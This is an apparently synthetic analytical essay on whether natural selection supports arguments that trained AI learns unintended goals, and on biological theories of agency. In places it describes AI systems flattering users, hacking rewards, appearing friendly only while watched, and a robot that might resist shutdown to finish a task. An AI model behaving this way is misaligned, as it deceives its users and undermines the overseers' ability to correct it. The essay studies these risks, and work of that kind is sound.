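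The human case is a good counterexample to the claim that a process selecting for one thing must produce a mind that wants that thing. Any stronger conclusion about AI depends on the fourth premise and on whether training resembles natural selection in the respects that caused the mismatch.

### The argument in 2019 and 2025

Most modern AI systems learn by gradient descent, which works out how a small change to each of a network's parameters would affect its score, then adjusts them all slightly to improve that score. In *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019) asked what happens if the resulting network is itself an optimiser. They define an optimiser as a system that searches through options for those that score well on an objective represented inside it. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle but isn't an optimiser,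 because its designer did all the searching. A network that plans could be an optimiser, and its objective may differ from the one used in training.

Hubinger and colleagues offered evolution as an illustration. Plants only follow rules that selection has favoured, but people make plans, and hardly anyone plans to make their own genes more common. In a footnote, they wrote that they did not expect the analogy to "live up to intense scrutiny".

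The main arguments that training can give an AI unintended goals don't depend on the comparison with natural selection. Suppose an agent learns to reach doors in mazes where every door is red. "Reach a door" and "reach something red" earn the same reward, so training can't favour one over the other. The two goals would lead to different behaviour only in a maze with, say, blue doors and red furniture. Training may fail to separate two goals even when the data shows which one is rewarded. If pressing a button always lights a lamp ten seconds later, and the reward arrives with the light, the timing shows that the reward is for the lamp. But training selects only on behaviour, and an agent that wants to press buttons behaves exactly like one that wants light.

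Hubinger and colleagues also explain why a proxy might be easier to learn. A child who dislikes pain can learn to avoid stubbing a toe without working out that it slightly lowers the chances of reproducing twenty years later, which a child who cared only about spreading its genes would have to do.

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, two long-standing advocates of halting the race to build more powerful AI, draw a stronger conclusion in *Brittle Unpredictable Proxies*, an online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). They think gradient descent, like natural selection, takes whatever shortcut improves behaviour soonest. Their example is a squirrel that hoards nuts by instinct. A squirrel that stored nuts in order to pass on its genes would need to understand winter, eating and mating, and its ancestors had to survive many winters before any brain could do that.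 Yudkowsky and Soares suggest that language models flatter people for the same reason, because "do what's genuinely helpful" and "do what makes the human say you're being helpful" both fit the training data.

They conclude that a much more capable AI would probably pursue something pointless by human standards, and that human extinction would be a side effect. The squirrel example supports the first step of this argument, that training can produce a drive nobody intended. It doesn't show how much such a drive will differ from the intended one, or what a system with that drive will do to people.

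### Different goals and sudden abilities

People often confuse two conclusions drawn from the human example. One is that trained goals may differ from intended ones. The other is that an AI's abilities may increase suddenly while its good behaviour fails to keep up, which Soares calls a sharp left turn. On this view, human abilities grew slowly for a very long time, and then people developed farming, science and contraception very quickly by evolutionary standards. On the podcast Clearer Thinking, Soares says that a small difference between what people pursued and what helped their genes became a big one after "a technological upgrade".

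Either could happen without the other. An agent can learn to pass tests instead of writing working programs, even with no sudden gain in ability, and a system with the intended goal could suddenly become much more capable. Critics have therefore challenged the two conclusions separately.

### Did culture cause the human jump?

Pope (2023), in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, argues that the jump in human abilities had a cause that AI training lacks. Animals learn throughout their lives, but he says nearly all of that learning is lost when they die. If a brain makes two updates a second, it makes about 1.2 billion in a 20-year generation, while natural selection takes one step. Culture let people pass on some of what they learned. Even if only one part in 10,000 survived, culture would have accumulated information about 100,000 times faster than genes did.

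Pope says AI developers can't make a similar gain by keeping learning that was previously lost, because they already put most of their computing power into training one large model, not millions of small ones that they delete. He compares evolution to a car company run by "insane space clowns" who fit landmines as hubcaps. Its cars explode, but other carmakers learn nothing from that. He accepts that AI could still improve quickly if AI systems did AI research or gathered their own training data, but thinks we should judge those possibilities from what we know about AI.

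The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Response to Quintin Pope's Evolution Provides No Evidence For the Sharp Left Turn* (2023), replies that those two possibilities are close counterparts of culture, since people also teach one another and prepare material for their children to learn from. He also argues that if human abilities had grown gradually over millions of years, and people had consciously tried to spread their genes, everyone would have found that reassuring about AI. The actual history must therefore be at least some evidence for concern.

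Pope replied in the comments that the jump is evidence for a general tendency only if it would have been less likely without one, and he thinks culture made it almost certain either way. Suppose we start with even odds that such a tendency exists, and that it would certainly have caused a jump. If culture alone would also certainly have caused one, the probability of a general tendency stays at 50 per cent. If culture alone had an 80 per cent chance of causing one, that probability rises to 56 per cent, and if culture alone had a 50 per cent chance, it rises to 67 per cent. So the disagreement is largely about how sure we can be that culture explains the jump.

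Jan Kulveit, another AI safety researcher, thinks we can't be sure at all. Animals had ways to pass on more than genes long before people did. Young animals imitate their parents, and beavers leave dams behind. In two regions of the monkey brain, about 10 per cent of neurons fire both when the monkey performs an action and when it sees another perform it, which looks like machinery for copying. If animals could already pass on more than genes, gaining that ability can't be what changed with people. Kulveit suggests that culture may have been a second evolutionary process, in which practices such as fire-making spread and improved. A commenter replied that imitation passes on how to do something but not why it works, so animals couldn't build on what they copied.

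The commenter's version of Pope's account seems plausible, but it is a guess about events that left little evidence, and Pope's claim of "no evidence" is too strong. Kulveit's doubts don't much support the idea of a jump in AI either. A good argument from analogy needs a known cause in the source case, and if we don't know why people leapt ahead, we can't tell what to look for in an AI system.

### People as new training runs

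Pope objects to the conclusion about goals for a different reason. Nobody alive today grew up in the ancestral environment, so it is wrong to treat people as if evolution had trained them there and then released them into the modern one. Each person's brain learns afresh from its own surroundings. Ancient and modern people are therefore separate training runs on different data, and it is no surprise that they want different things.

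Mowshowitz doesn't find this comforting. If a system's eventual goals depend on the details of its training run, developers who keep changing the data and methods have little reason to expect the same result each time.

Pope is right about tastes that people learn, but they also inherit some of what they learn from. *Brittle Unpredictable Proxies* describes how genes connected taste buds to the brain's reward system in ancestors who ate very different food. That connection did go unchanged into a world full of sweets. In AI terms, though, it is more like a reward that developers designed for one setting and reused in another. That can certainly go wrong, but the fault is in the reward, whereas Hubinger and colleagues were worried about a system that learns the wrong goal from the right reward. (*E. coli* drawn to a sugar it can't digest is also following an inherited response, and there is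 no sign that it learned a goal.)

Language models now often produce long chains of reasoning before they answer, and one reader of Pope's post asked whether this makes them more like animals, which learn a lot between steps of selection. Another reader pointed out that developers can adjust a model in response to the reasoning itself, while natural selection can't pass an animal's experiences to its offspring through their genes. The model also begins each chain with everything it has already learned, including about human values.

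### Was fitness ever the target?

Kaj Sotala, a writer on AI risk, objects to the first premise. He says that fitness measures how strongly selection is acting and is not something selection aims at. Selection sometimes favours bacteria that make a toxin and its antidote, and sometimes favours bacteria that save resources by making neither. *Concepts of fitness and selection* (2013) supports him on the biology. It examines four definitions of fitness and argues that under each one, fitness can be understood as a measure of the intensity of selection, so the basic theory of evolution can do without the term.

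If selection never consistently favoured one thing, people can't have turned away from it. Sotala adds that developers can train an AI system on a single goal from the start, so it might end up better matched to that goal than people are to fitness.

A commenter accepted most of the biology but argued that the analogy still holds, because it requires only that evolution produced abstract drives, such as curiosity and the fear of death, that don't prescribe particular actions. Such drives can lead to entirely new behaviour when circumstances change. For most of history nobody could eradicate a disease, but the motives people already had later led them to mass-produce medicines, set up international health bodies and eradicate smallpox. An AI system with abstract drives could likewise start doing things that nobody had seen in training.

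Sotala replied that people in the distant past would have understood why we eradicated smallpox. If an AI's drives carried over to new situations as well as that one did, we would probably be pleased. That is fair, but the drive behind eradicating smallpox was a good one. A bad drive that carried over equally well would produce new kinds of harm.

One can repair the first premise by saying that selection favoured whatever helped reproduction at the time. People still inherited desires that once helped reproduction and now often don't. But without a fixed target, nobody can say how far people have moved from it, and the more alarming versions of the argument depend on that distance being large.

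### Human numbers

In *Evolution Solved Alignment (what sharp left turn?)* (2023), Jacob Cannell uses the same example to argue for optimism. He takes the number of copies of human genes as evolution's measure of success, and estimates that people have done more than 10,000 times better than a typical species of great ape. Failure, in his view, would have meant becoming too clever to reproduce and dying out, and he knows of no buried cities left by an intelligent species that did so. Few people consciously try to spread their genes, but he argues that this doesn't matter, because a brain that did only that would probably have been a worse design.

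Commenters answered that selection favours genes that become more common relative to other genes, whatever happens to the size of the population. Suppose carriers of a gene leave 5 per cent more offspring than non-carriers, but the gene's spread lowers everyone's reproduction, by 10 per cent once everyone has it. The gene would go from 1 per cent of the population to 99 per cent in about 190 generations. A previously stable population would then be shrinking by about 5.5 per cent a generation. Cannell replied that competition between larger groups holds such genes back, and that people aren't a failure by any reasonable measure.

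*A lot of people want kids*, another of Yudkowsky and Soares's supplements, looks at what people choose. Sperm banks pay donors rather than charge them, and birth rates are falling. Yudkowsky and Soares also imagine a treatment that prevents illness by replacing all the DNA in a child's cells with something else. They expect most parents would welcome it, which would show that parents care about their children rather than their genes.

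Cannell has a good argument that a mismatch need not lead to disaster, since people's desires differ from what selection favoured and there are still eight billion of us. But his evidence comes from only one species, and he admits that people could not have observed their own extinction. He also doesn't dispute the mismatch, so his numbers don't weaken the conclusion about goals.

### How natural selection and gradient training differ

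| | Natural selection | Gradient training |
|---|---|---|
| What changes | The genome, which shapes how a brain grows and learns | The network's parameters, directly |
| Information in each update | A few bits per generation, in a genome of about 750 megabytes | A separate correction for each of billions or trillions of parameters, for every batch of text |
| Inspection and correction | None | Developers can test the network, change its data or rewards and retrain it, but can explain little of its behaviour from its parameters |
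| Stability of the objective | Shifts with the surroundings and with competitors | Usually fixed within a stage of training, but often different in the next stage |

The figures for information come from *Deep Differences Between AIs and Evolved Species*, also by Yudkowsky and Soares. They argue that the small genome matters because it forced natural selection to find simple solutions. Real honesty and friendliness took fewer genes to encode than a complete guide to when lying is safe. A network has room for that guide, so it could learn to seem friendly without being friendly.

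Hubinger and colleagues start from the same difference and reach a more hopeful conclusion. Early humans could see food and feel pain, but they couldn't learn from their senses that DNA existed. To want to spread their genes, they would have needed an inborn model of genetics, which would have been hard to fit through what they call "the information funnel of DNA". A language model is trained on a great deal of text about what people want. The genome's limited capacity explains both why people didn't come to aim at spreading their genes and why many of them are honest, so we can't predict from it alone whether a network will do better or worse.

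Writers also disagree about which biological process corresponds to gradient descent. *natural selection vs gradient descent*, a question posted on the forum LessWrong, suggests that selection shapes a brain's structure and its rules for learning, whereas gradient descent is itself a rule for learning. That would make training more like learning in childhood than like evolution. Buckman, in *Gradient Descent Is Not Learning, But Evolution*, argues in effect that evolution and gradient descent share the same mathematics. Under a few assumptions, the expected change in a trait follows the gradient of fitness, just as the change in a parameter follows the gradient of the score. But knowing the equation for how traits or parameters change isn't enough to tell whether the result is an instinct, a plan or a goal.

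The third row of the table matters most for safety. Developers are more like dog breeders than like natural selection, because they choose what to reward and can look for problems in advance. A breeder who wants gentle dogs can see how they behave with strangers and stop breeding from those that bite. This check would fail if the dogs were gentle only while the breeder was watching, but natural selection has no such check.

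The analogy is also separate from AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks's claim that AI systems will themselves undergo natural selection and acquire drives for self-preservation and dominance. That claim depends on whether AI systems copy themselves with variation, as cancer cells do, and not on how training works. Boudry and Friederich examine its limits in *The Selfish Machine*.

### Experiments on misgeneralised goals

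Experiments with AI now show, without relying on evolution, that a trained system can pursue the wrong goal. In an early experiment by Langosco and colleagues, described in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an agent learned to collect a coin that was always in the same place. When the researchers moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old location. *Institutional AI* (2026) adds that the agent still avoided obstacles competently on the way. That competence distinguishes goal misgeneralisation, in which a system keeps its abilities in a new setting but uses them for the wrong end, from simple failure.

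In another test, agents collected keys to open chests. During training there were twice as many chests as keys, so it made sense to pick up every key. When the researchers reversed the proportions, the agents still collected all the keys, though half of them were useless. This closely resembles the sugar example, except that the agents' training conditions are known, while what our ancestors ate is uncertain.

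A low score alone can't show whether an agent is pursuing the wrong goal or has just become confused. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) describes a check that uses levels where the intended goal and a proxy lead to different behaviour. In its version of the keys task, a mouse could reach at most three chests in the test levels, so a mouse carrying more than three keys was probably collecting them for their own sake. The researchers also scored each agent on the proxy, which they never used in training. Agents that did badly at the real task tended to do well on the proxy, so they were still competent.

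The training method in that work is meant to prevent the problem. Regret is the gap between the best possible score on a level and the agent's score, and the method concentrates training on levels with high regret, which are often those where a proxy fails. Early humans had no sweet shops, so natural selection could not test in one whether they wanted nutrition or sugar. Developers can run equivalent tests on agents, provided that they or their software can construct the right ones.

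Developers may not think of a test that would show which goal an agent has learned. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) gives the example of an agent trained to predict whether code is correct. Even if every training label is right, the agent may learn to predict the label a human engineer would give. The two goals lead to different predictions only on code that would fool the engineer, and an engineer can't easily write a test containing mistakes he would miss.

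### Goals that persist through later training

Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, studied how an agent's training history affects what it pursues later. Their agents moved through 8-by-8 mazes, earning 1 point for reaching an object of a particular colour and shape and losing 0.1 for every step that didn't reach it. The researchers trained 12 agents on one object each, then gave eight copies of each agent a second round of training, each copy on a different object, which made 108 agents including the original 12. They then tested each agent 100 times on each of 276 pairs of objects, with both objects in the maze. The objects included one colour and two shapes that no agent had met in training.

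Nothing in the training required the agents to have consistent preferences between unfamiliar objects, but they mostly did. Brown and Young gave each object a score for each agent, and assumed that the chance of choosing A over B depends on the difference between their scores:

P(A over B) = 1/(1 + e^−(score of A − score of B))

If A scores one point more than B, the agent should choose A 73 per cent of the time. If B also scores one point more than C, the agent should choose A over C 88 per cent of the time. Scores fitted to three quarters of the pairs correctly predicted the more popular object in 89.7 per cent of the remaining pairs, compared with 50 per cent for guessing.

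After the second round, the agents were also still attracted to features they had learned to value in the first, even when the second goal didn't have them. A feature that appeared in both goals became more attractive and made the agent value the new feature less.

Brown and Young explain this with a simple model of training, in which each round raises the value of the goal object to a fixed level by increasing the value of its features. Suppose that level is 4, all features start at 0, and the agent learns about each equally fast.

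| Training | Red | Black | Cross |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red cross | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Red cross, then black cross | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| Black cross only | 0 | 2 | 2 |

After the first round, a black cross is already worth 2, so the second round adds only 2 more, split between "black" and "cross". Although the agent has just learned to fetch black crosses, it values red more than black. If offered a red ring and a black ring, it would choose the red one in about 73 per cent of the runs in which it reached either.

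In the full model, features differ in how strongly they affect learning. Shape usually mattered more than colour, probably because of the type of network. Brown and Young fitted the model's 57 settings to 298 agents, including some trained with distracting objects in the maze. The model predicted the agents' preferences better than a version that ignored everything before the last round. A version that ignored the order of the rounds did nearly as well, so what an agent had learned mattered more than the order in which it had learned it.

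These results help to answer Pope's objection that modern people are new training runs rather than old systems in a new environment. Even if this is true of people, the agents trained in two rounds were the same networks throughout, and their parameters still carried the effects of the first round. Developers also train language models in several stages without starting again, so on this point the argument from natural selection fits AI systems better than it fits humans.

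The experiment was limited to one kind of network and one kind of task, and it trained each agent only once, so chance may have affected individual agents. It also tested only behaviour, so the scores show that an agent's choices are consistent, but not that it represents a goal or searches for ways to reach it, which is what Hubinger and colleagues meant by an optimiser. A preference for red over black in a small maze is also very different from the goals that Yudkowsky and Soares fear.

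### What the analogy still adds

Evolution now adds very little support for the claim that trained goals may differ from intended ones, because experimenters have seen this happen in systems they trained themselves. They can also choose the reward, change the environment and repeat the training. The human case is still a vivid way to explain the idea and a source of hypotheses, such as that a system will overvalue something that was scarce in training.

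People still use evolution as evidence for the claim about sudden abilities because the claim concerns AI systems that don't exist yet. Pope proposes an experiment that could partly replace this evidence. Researchers would pick a method for making models behave well and a separate advance that makes models more capable, then measure whether adding the advance weakens the method. Mowshowitz objects that today's methods may fail only at levels of ability that no current system has reached, so success now would prove little. Researchers could at least repeat the test on increasingly capable models. If the methods weakened more after larger gains in ability, that would be better evidence for a sharp left turn than human history, which happened only once and nobody can rerun without culture.

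## The argument that only living things have goals

Some biologists and philosophers argue that only living things have goals, so an "AI agent" isn't an agent. They would say that the maze agents that collected useless keys, which seem to have had the wrong goal, had no goal at all, because nothing can go well or badly for a program. They base this view on self-production, the way an organism keeps making and repairing itself. Philosophers call the theory the organisational account of agency, because it traces agency to the way an organism's parts depend on one another.

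### How upkeep gives a cell a stake

Jaeger (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence is Algorithmic Mimicry*, describes three processes in a free-living cell that keep one another going.

| Process | What it provides | What it depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Synthesis | Protein chains, fats and the building blocks of DNA | Working enzymes |
| Folding and assembly | Working enzymes, membranes and transport proteins | Newly made materials, and the right conditions inside the cell |
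| Transport across the membrane | The right conditions inside the cell | A membrane and working transport proteins |

Everything in the last column also appears in the middle one. The cell takes in energy and nutrients, but it makes whatever its processes need to use them. A candle flame also keeps itself going, by melting wax and drawing in air, but it can't make a wick.

If this loop stops, the cell falls apart. Defenders of the account think this is why some things are good or bad for a cell, whatever anyone thinks of them. Food keeps the loop going and poison breaks it. Soto and Sonnenschein (2025), in *Could Machines Develop Autonomous Agency?*, cite the biologist Xavier Bichat's old remark that rocks and planets don't get ill.

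Alvaro Moreno and Matteo Mossio say in their 2015 book *Biological Autonomy* that a system that keeps itself going is an agent only if it also acts on its surroundings in ways that help it survive, as a bacterium does when it swims towards food. In 2009 Xabier Barandiaran, Ezequiel Di Paolo and Marieke Rohde defined an agent as a system that does something by itself "according to its own goals or norms". They set three conditions: the system's own activity must make it a distinct individual, it must generate its own norms, and it must be the source of its interactions with its surroundings. A fish meets the last condition when it swims, but not when a current carries it.

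In *Transforming Agency*, Barandiaran and Almendros (2024) apply these conditions to language models. A model's parameters stay fixed while it answers, so nothing it writes makes or changes the model. The model doesn't generate its own norms, and it usually waits for someone to prompt it. They conclude that it fails the first two conditions and partly fails the third, and they call it "a library-that-talks". Their technical description mostly covers GPT-3, a model from 2020. A language-model agent does better on the third condition, since it starts many exchanges itself. It may also keep notes that change what it does next, but it doesn't make or repair the computer it runs on.

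### Jaeger's three contrasts

Jaeger sets out three differences between organisms and algorithms, the first of which is self-production. An organism's primary goal is to stay alive, and nobody gave it that goal. An algorithm's goals always come from the people who supply its instructions, data and target. This is true even of a language model, whose task may be as general as completing text. He would therefore drop the term "AI agent" and rename the whole field "algorithmic mimicry".

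His second contrast is embodiment. Engineers keep software separate from hardware so that one machine can run many programs, but a cell has no such division. Its DNA encodes the enzymes that read it, and those enzymes work only after folding into shape, which depends on physical conditions in the cell as well as on the DNA sequence. A program, by contrast, can affect the world only through its users or through equipment that somebody else provides.

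The source of the equipment doesn't seem to matter. If a paralysed woman moves a cursor through a brain implant, she is the one moving it, even though engineers built the implant. Embodiment seems to matter mainly because a system can't produce itself without a body.

Jaeger borrows the terms "small world" and "large world" from the statistician Leonard Savage for the third contrast. In a small world, such as a game of chess, every problem has a definite start and end and a fixed set of possible moves. Organisms live in a large world, where information is scarce and often misleading, and they have to work out what matters before they can solve anything. Jaeger thinks even a bacterium does this, because it has evolved ways to tell nutrients from toxins.

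The bacterium is a poor example because *E. coli* responds only to what its receptors detect, and Adler's mutants swam towards a sugar they couldn't digest. If evolved receptors are enough to cope with a large world, Jaeger needs to explain why trained networks couldn't also cope with one. He can answer that an AI system receives only data in a format that people chose. But someone who asks a coding agent to "make the website faster" hasn't given it a fixed set of moves, and the agent has to decide which files and complaints are relevant. Jaeger also wrote in 2023 that researchers had made very little progress on common sense in 70 years, but Barandiaran and Almendros, who agree with him that language models aren't agents, list several tests of common-sense reasoning that such models have passed.

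Soto and Sonnenschein think machines are unlikely to develop even minimal agency, which in their view only cells can have. Besides self-maintenance, they stress that every organism has a history, because it comes from an earlier organism, and that its functions can't be separated from its materials. History seems to add little to their argument. Nobody can yet build a fully autonomous cell from scratch (López-Díaz and Gershenson 2026, *A Matter of Time*), but if chemists did assemble an exact copy of a living bacterium, it would feed, repair itself and swim just as the original does, and it would be strange to say that only the original had goals. As for materials, Soto and Sonnenschein would need to show what a cell's particular chemistry contributes besides making self-production possible.

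### Goals, and goals of one's own

Jaeger's argument therefore depends mainly on the first of his contrasts. Today's AI systems don't make or maintain themselves, so nothing is good or bad for them in the way that food and poison are for a cell. In this sense they have no goals of their own. They may still have goals in another sense, and Jaeger accepts that algorithms can have purposes, contain models of the world and choose between tasks to some extent.

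A coding agent that keeps trying different repairs until the tests pass shows persistence and plasticity, regardless of who gave it the task. Jaeger could reply that passing tests does nothing for the agent, whereas drinking keeps a thirsty animal alive. That difference is real, but it concerns who benefits from the goal, and something can pursue a goal without benefiting from it.

Some goals in machines don't come from their makers either. In the coin experiment, nobody gave the agent the goal of reaching the coin's old location, and getting there did nothing to sustain the agent. Jaeger might say that it had no goal and was only running a badly trained program. But it steered around obstacles to reach one particular spot, and anyone predicting its path would need to know which spot.

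A goal can also be an agent's "own" in the sense that it reflects what the agent has learned, whether or not it serves the agent's survival. According to *Artificial Agency and Large Language Models* (2024), single-celled organisms regulate themselves but aren't "authentic", because their reactions to light, for example, seem to depend entirely on what kind of organism they are and not on what each has learned. By that standard, the goals of an artificial agent that changes its methods after reading notes on its past work might be more its own than a bacterium's are.

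Many human goals don't fit the organisational account well either. Winning a chess tournament doesn't keep anyone alive, and climbing a dangerous mountain may kill the climber. We call such goals a person's own because the person chose them or would stand by them on reflection. Self-production may explain why anything matters to a living creature, but we can't use it to tell which of a person's goals are their own.

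López-Díaz and Gershenson share much of this approach but separate ideas that it tends to conflate. They call a system autonomous if it regenerates the parts that keep it going, goal-directed if it tends to keep itself viable, and an agent if it also anticipates what may happen and adjusts how it interacts with its surroundings accordingly. They warn that work like Moreno and Mossio's risks treating agency as something life provides without explaining how. They also say that having an internal purpose isn't enough to distinguish every organism from every possible machine.

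### The neutrophil and the self-repairing robot

Like other living cells, a neutrophil makes and repairs its own parts. But it moves towards infections, where it usually dies, and it prioritizes signals from the infection over other signals. If its main goal were to stay alive, it would keep away from infections.

Jaeger doesn't discuss neutrophils, but he says that most organisms that sacrifice themselves do so for their offspring, relatives or others of their species. That could cover the neutrophil, which shares its genes with the rest of the body. But this explanation relies on natural selection, not on the neutrophil maintaining itself.

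A better reply is that the body is the agent. The body makes neutrophils and they protect it, so together they form a self-maintaining loop. On this view, the neutrophil pursues a target that belongs to the body. But then a thing can pursue a target steadily, and rank it above others, without the target being its own. An AI agent could be in the same position. It might even be part of such a loop, if the company that runs it pays for its servers with money the agent earns.

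The opposite question is whether adding self-production would turn a machine's goals into real ones. A delivery robot that replaces its worn wheels with new ones from a shelf does less than a cell, because a factory made the wheels. But if the robot had a workshop that made every part of both the robot and the workshop, including the computer chips, from raw materials and sunlight, a table like the one for the cell would close for the robot and workshop together. On the organisational account, they would then have a stake in their own upkeep.

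Jaeger thinks such machines are a very long way off, if they are possible at all. A program would have to make its own hardware to suit its own goals, and nobody knows what kind of computer could have such goals. The program would also need far more adaptable materials than we have. The closest existing technology is chips that software can rewire within limits, but the software can't make the chips. Jaeger doesn't think simulating self-production would be enough. A simulated cell doesn't starve when the power fails, because somebody can save it and restart it later.

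Suppose engineers did build the robot and its workshop. The robot would still find addresses and drive round closed roads exactly as it did before. On the organisational account it would now have one goal of its own, its upkeep, while the deliveries would still serve its customers. So self-production would add a goal, but it wouldn't change how the robot pursued the one it already had. Similarly, a man whose kidneys have failed depends on a machine for part of his upkeep, but he doesn't want things any less. (A defender could fairly say that most of his loop is still intact.)

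### Agency as a set of capacities

The main alternative to the organisational account defines agency by what a system can do. *Agency in Humans and AI* (Chai and Railton, 2025), a working paper updated in July 2026, lists seven capacities that a system can have to varying degrees. The right-hand column gives examples of what each might look like in a coding agent.

| Capacity | What it involves | In a coding agent |
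|---|---|---|
| Representation | Keeping track of the surroundings, oneself and the available actions | Recording what the files contain and what it has tried |
| Goal-directedness | Using resources to reach a goal | Working until the tests pass |
| Expectation | Judging how well each action is likely to turn out | Predicting which change will remove the error |
| Decision-making | Choosing an action and starting it | Making that change |
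| Planning and self-monitoring | Carrying out a sequence of actions over time | Splitting the repair into steps and checking each one |
| Learning | Revising expectations when results differ from them | Dropping a theory after a failed test |
| Autonomy | Doing all this without outside control | Working without approval for each step |

Chai and Railton see no good reason to deny that a sponge larva or a robot vacuum cleaner is an agent, provided we remember how limited both are. The larva can swim towards light, dodge immediate threats and find a place on a reef to settle, but it can't plan. The vacuum cleaner they have in mind maps a room and starts itself when dust builds up. Chai and Railton accept that people set most of the goals of today's AI agents, which choose only their sub-goals and plans, but they don't think agency requires a system to set its own final goals.

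Defenders of the organisational account object that if agency is defined by a list of capacities, someone other than the agent has to define success and failure. Soto and Sonnenschein ask who would judge whether an AI's action had succeeded, the supposed agent or its creator. If a vacuum cleaner's dust sensor breaks and always reads "clean", the machine never starts and the floor gets dirtier. The owner will call that a failure, but nothing has gone wrong for the vacuum cleaner.

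Part of this objection can be answered. We can tell what a system is trying to do by finding the state it works to bring about, and say it fails when it doesn't reach that state. The vacuum cleaner works to lower the sensor's reading, so it fails by that standard if it runs for an hour and the reading stays high. This standard is based on how the machine works now, and it can differ from what the owner wants.

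But a system can fail at something without being harmed. The vacuum cleaner is no worse off if the reading stays high, while a bacterium that can't find food will eventually die. Unlike a list of capacities, the organisational account can explain that difference. A list of capacities is more useful for predicting what a system will do, because a prediction has to include what the system pursues and how well, whether or not failure would harm it.

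### From goals to moral standing

Bekkers and Ciaunica (2026), in *Position*, use self-production to decide whether switching off an AI could wrong it. They imagine a world so short of energy that two systems need the same plug. One is an AI that says it is conscious and begs to stay on. The other keeps alive a baby born at 36 weeks, who can't speak. They would unplug the AI, and they claim that this wouldn't harm it.

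Nearly everyone would save the baby, but that doesn't show the AI has no moral standing. People who would rescue a child before a dog don't conclude that dogs can't be harmed.

For the stronger claim, Bekkers and Ciaunica rely on a theory they call Biological Idealism, which holds that conscious experience is a basic part of reality and that anything that has experiences must appear in the physical world as a living, self-producing body. If that is true, no machine of the present kind has experiences. But the organisational account doesn't imply any of this. Jaeger, for example, gives a single cell a "point of view" while denying that it has any mental representations. Bekkers and Ciaunica acknowledge that evidence alone can't settle which theory of reality is right, and they defend theirs as more coherent and as needing fewer assumptions.

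Their standard also seems to include too much. They say a living thing is a subject because of the process by which it keeps itself going. Bacteria also keep themselves going, yet hardly anyone thinks it's wrong to kill them by washing one's hands. So something else, perhaps the ability to feel pain, must explain why the baby matters so much more. We would then have to ask whether a machine could have that too.

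Having goals of one's own therefore isn't enough for moral standing. Whether it is necessary depends on whether a system that doesn't maintain itself could suffer, and we can't tell that from the organisational account alone. Chai and Railton see little reason to think existing AI agents have conscious experiences, though they add that very little is known about the physical basis of experience.

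### From goals to danger

Jaeger also concludes that a misaligned AI system acting freely is extremely unlikely, because algorithms can affect the world only through people. He thinks we should worry instead about what narrow AI tools do to human behaviour.

The argument is weakest when it is used to dismiss the risks of artificial agents. A landmine has no goals, and it kills people. A driverless taxi brakes and turns without waiting for anyone's approval, although engineers built its brakes and a passenger chose the destination. Chai and Railton point out that AI systems already make financial trades and regulate potentially dangerous industrial processes. They see the loss of human control as a risk that comes with agency, even when people have set the goals.

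Jaeger's argument counts against the idea that AI systems will want to survive simply because animals do. But a system can have a reason to avoid being switched off without valuing its own existence. If the delivery robot has to deliver a parcel by noon and someone plans to switch it off at eleven, it must stay on to make the delivery. A robot that plans well enough to notice this might try to prevent the shutdown. Only experiments can show whether present AI agents behave this way.

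Soto and Sonnenschein say that any terrible consequences of AI will be totally attributable to the people who design and use it, but they still want governments to regulate it. Their claim is about blame, and a disaster can be just as large when people are responsible for it. Barandiaran and Almendros warn against drawing comfort from the view that language models are mere statistics. People who take that view tend to think the main danger is that others will believe the hype, so they overlook what the systems can do.

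Soto and Sonnenschein were responding to *Modelling the Threat from AI* (Hossaini, 2025), which appeared in the same special issue of the journal *Organisms*. Hossaini agrees with them and with Jaeger that living things have a kind of agency that today's machines lack. He also thinks that intelligence by itself doesn't motivate anything. But he worries about what would happen if machines acquired biological agency, which he thinks could happen long before they became superintelligent. Machines that sought energy and copied themselves could spread like zebra mussels, an invasive shellfish, without being clever, and he notes that bacteria, which aren't clever either, kill more people than smart bombs do.

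Hossaini would ban machines from collecting energy directly from their surroundings. He would also look for unusual patterns of energy use on the internet, in case self-maintaining programs have already appeared there, and would use methods from epidemiology to contain any outbreak.

His evidence that such machines are close is thin. He cites a simulated network, modelled on bees, that could count, and a crude robot that learned to avoid obstacles. Both show that simple systems can do surprisingly difficult things, but neither reproduced or looked for energy. He also treats collecting energy as self-production, though the two are very different. His ban would cover a weather station with a solar panel, because it collects its own energy, but not an AI agent in a data centre, which runs on mains electricity. An energy audit could also miss an agent that did harm while using no more power than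 usual.

Jaeger and Hossaini disagree mostly about how hard it is to build a self-producing machine, and Jaeger has the better case on that question. But Hossaini looks for danger mainly in machines that resemble organisms, while Jaeger looks for it mainly in harmful or deceptive uses of narrow AI tools. Both therefore pay too little attention to capable systems that pursue goals without maintaining themselves.

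### Does a lack of inner motivation cause reward hacking?

Kiefer (2025), in *On the possibility of deep alignment*, argues that the lack of inner motivation in AI systems could itself make them misbehave. He says this lack "predicts pathologies like reward hacking", in which a system gets a high score in a way its designers didn't intend. For example, a cleaning robot that earns its reward when its camera detects no mess might avoid looking at messy rooms.

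In Kiefer's view, a living thing's desires depend on random physical variation in its body, which its structure channels but never fully controls, so even deep drives can change. A digital computer must suppress such variation to run a program exactly. A program that only maximises a reward therefore has no reason to pass up a trick that increases it. People with addictions also pursue a reward at the expense of what it was for, but they can come to want something else. Kiefer expects reward hacking to get worse, other things being equal, as AI systems learn more about the world and themselves. If he is right, a system with no goals of its own is less safe in at least this way.

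Inner motivation does not always prevent reward hacking. In 1954 James Olds and Peter Milner found that rats would repeatedly press a lever to receive electrical pulses to parts of their brains. *E. coli* is also alive, and the galactose mutants had no reason to turn away from the sugar they couldn't use, just as the robot has no reason to look at the mess. Kiefer would have to claim that living things hack rewards less often, or that some of them can stop.

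A useful test of Kiefer's prediction would have to change the kind of motivation a model has while keeping its ability the same. Training weaker and stronger models with the same flawed reward and counting how often each exploits the flaw would not be enough. If the stronger models did so more often, that would fit the prediction, but it would also fit the simpler explanation that they are better at finding loopholes.

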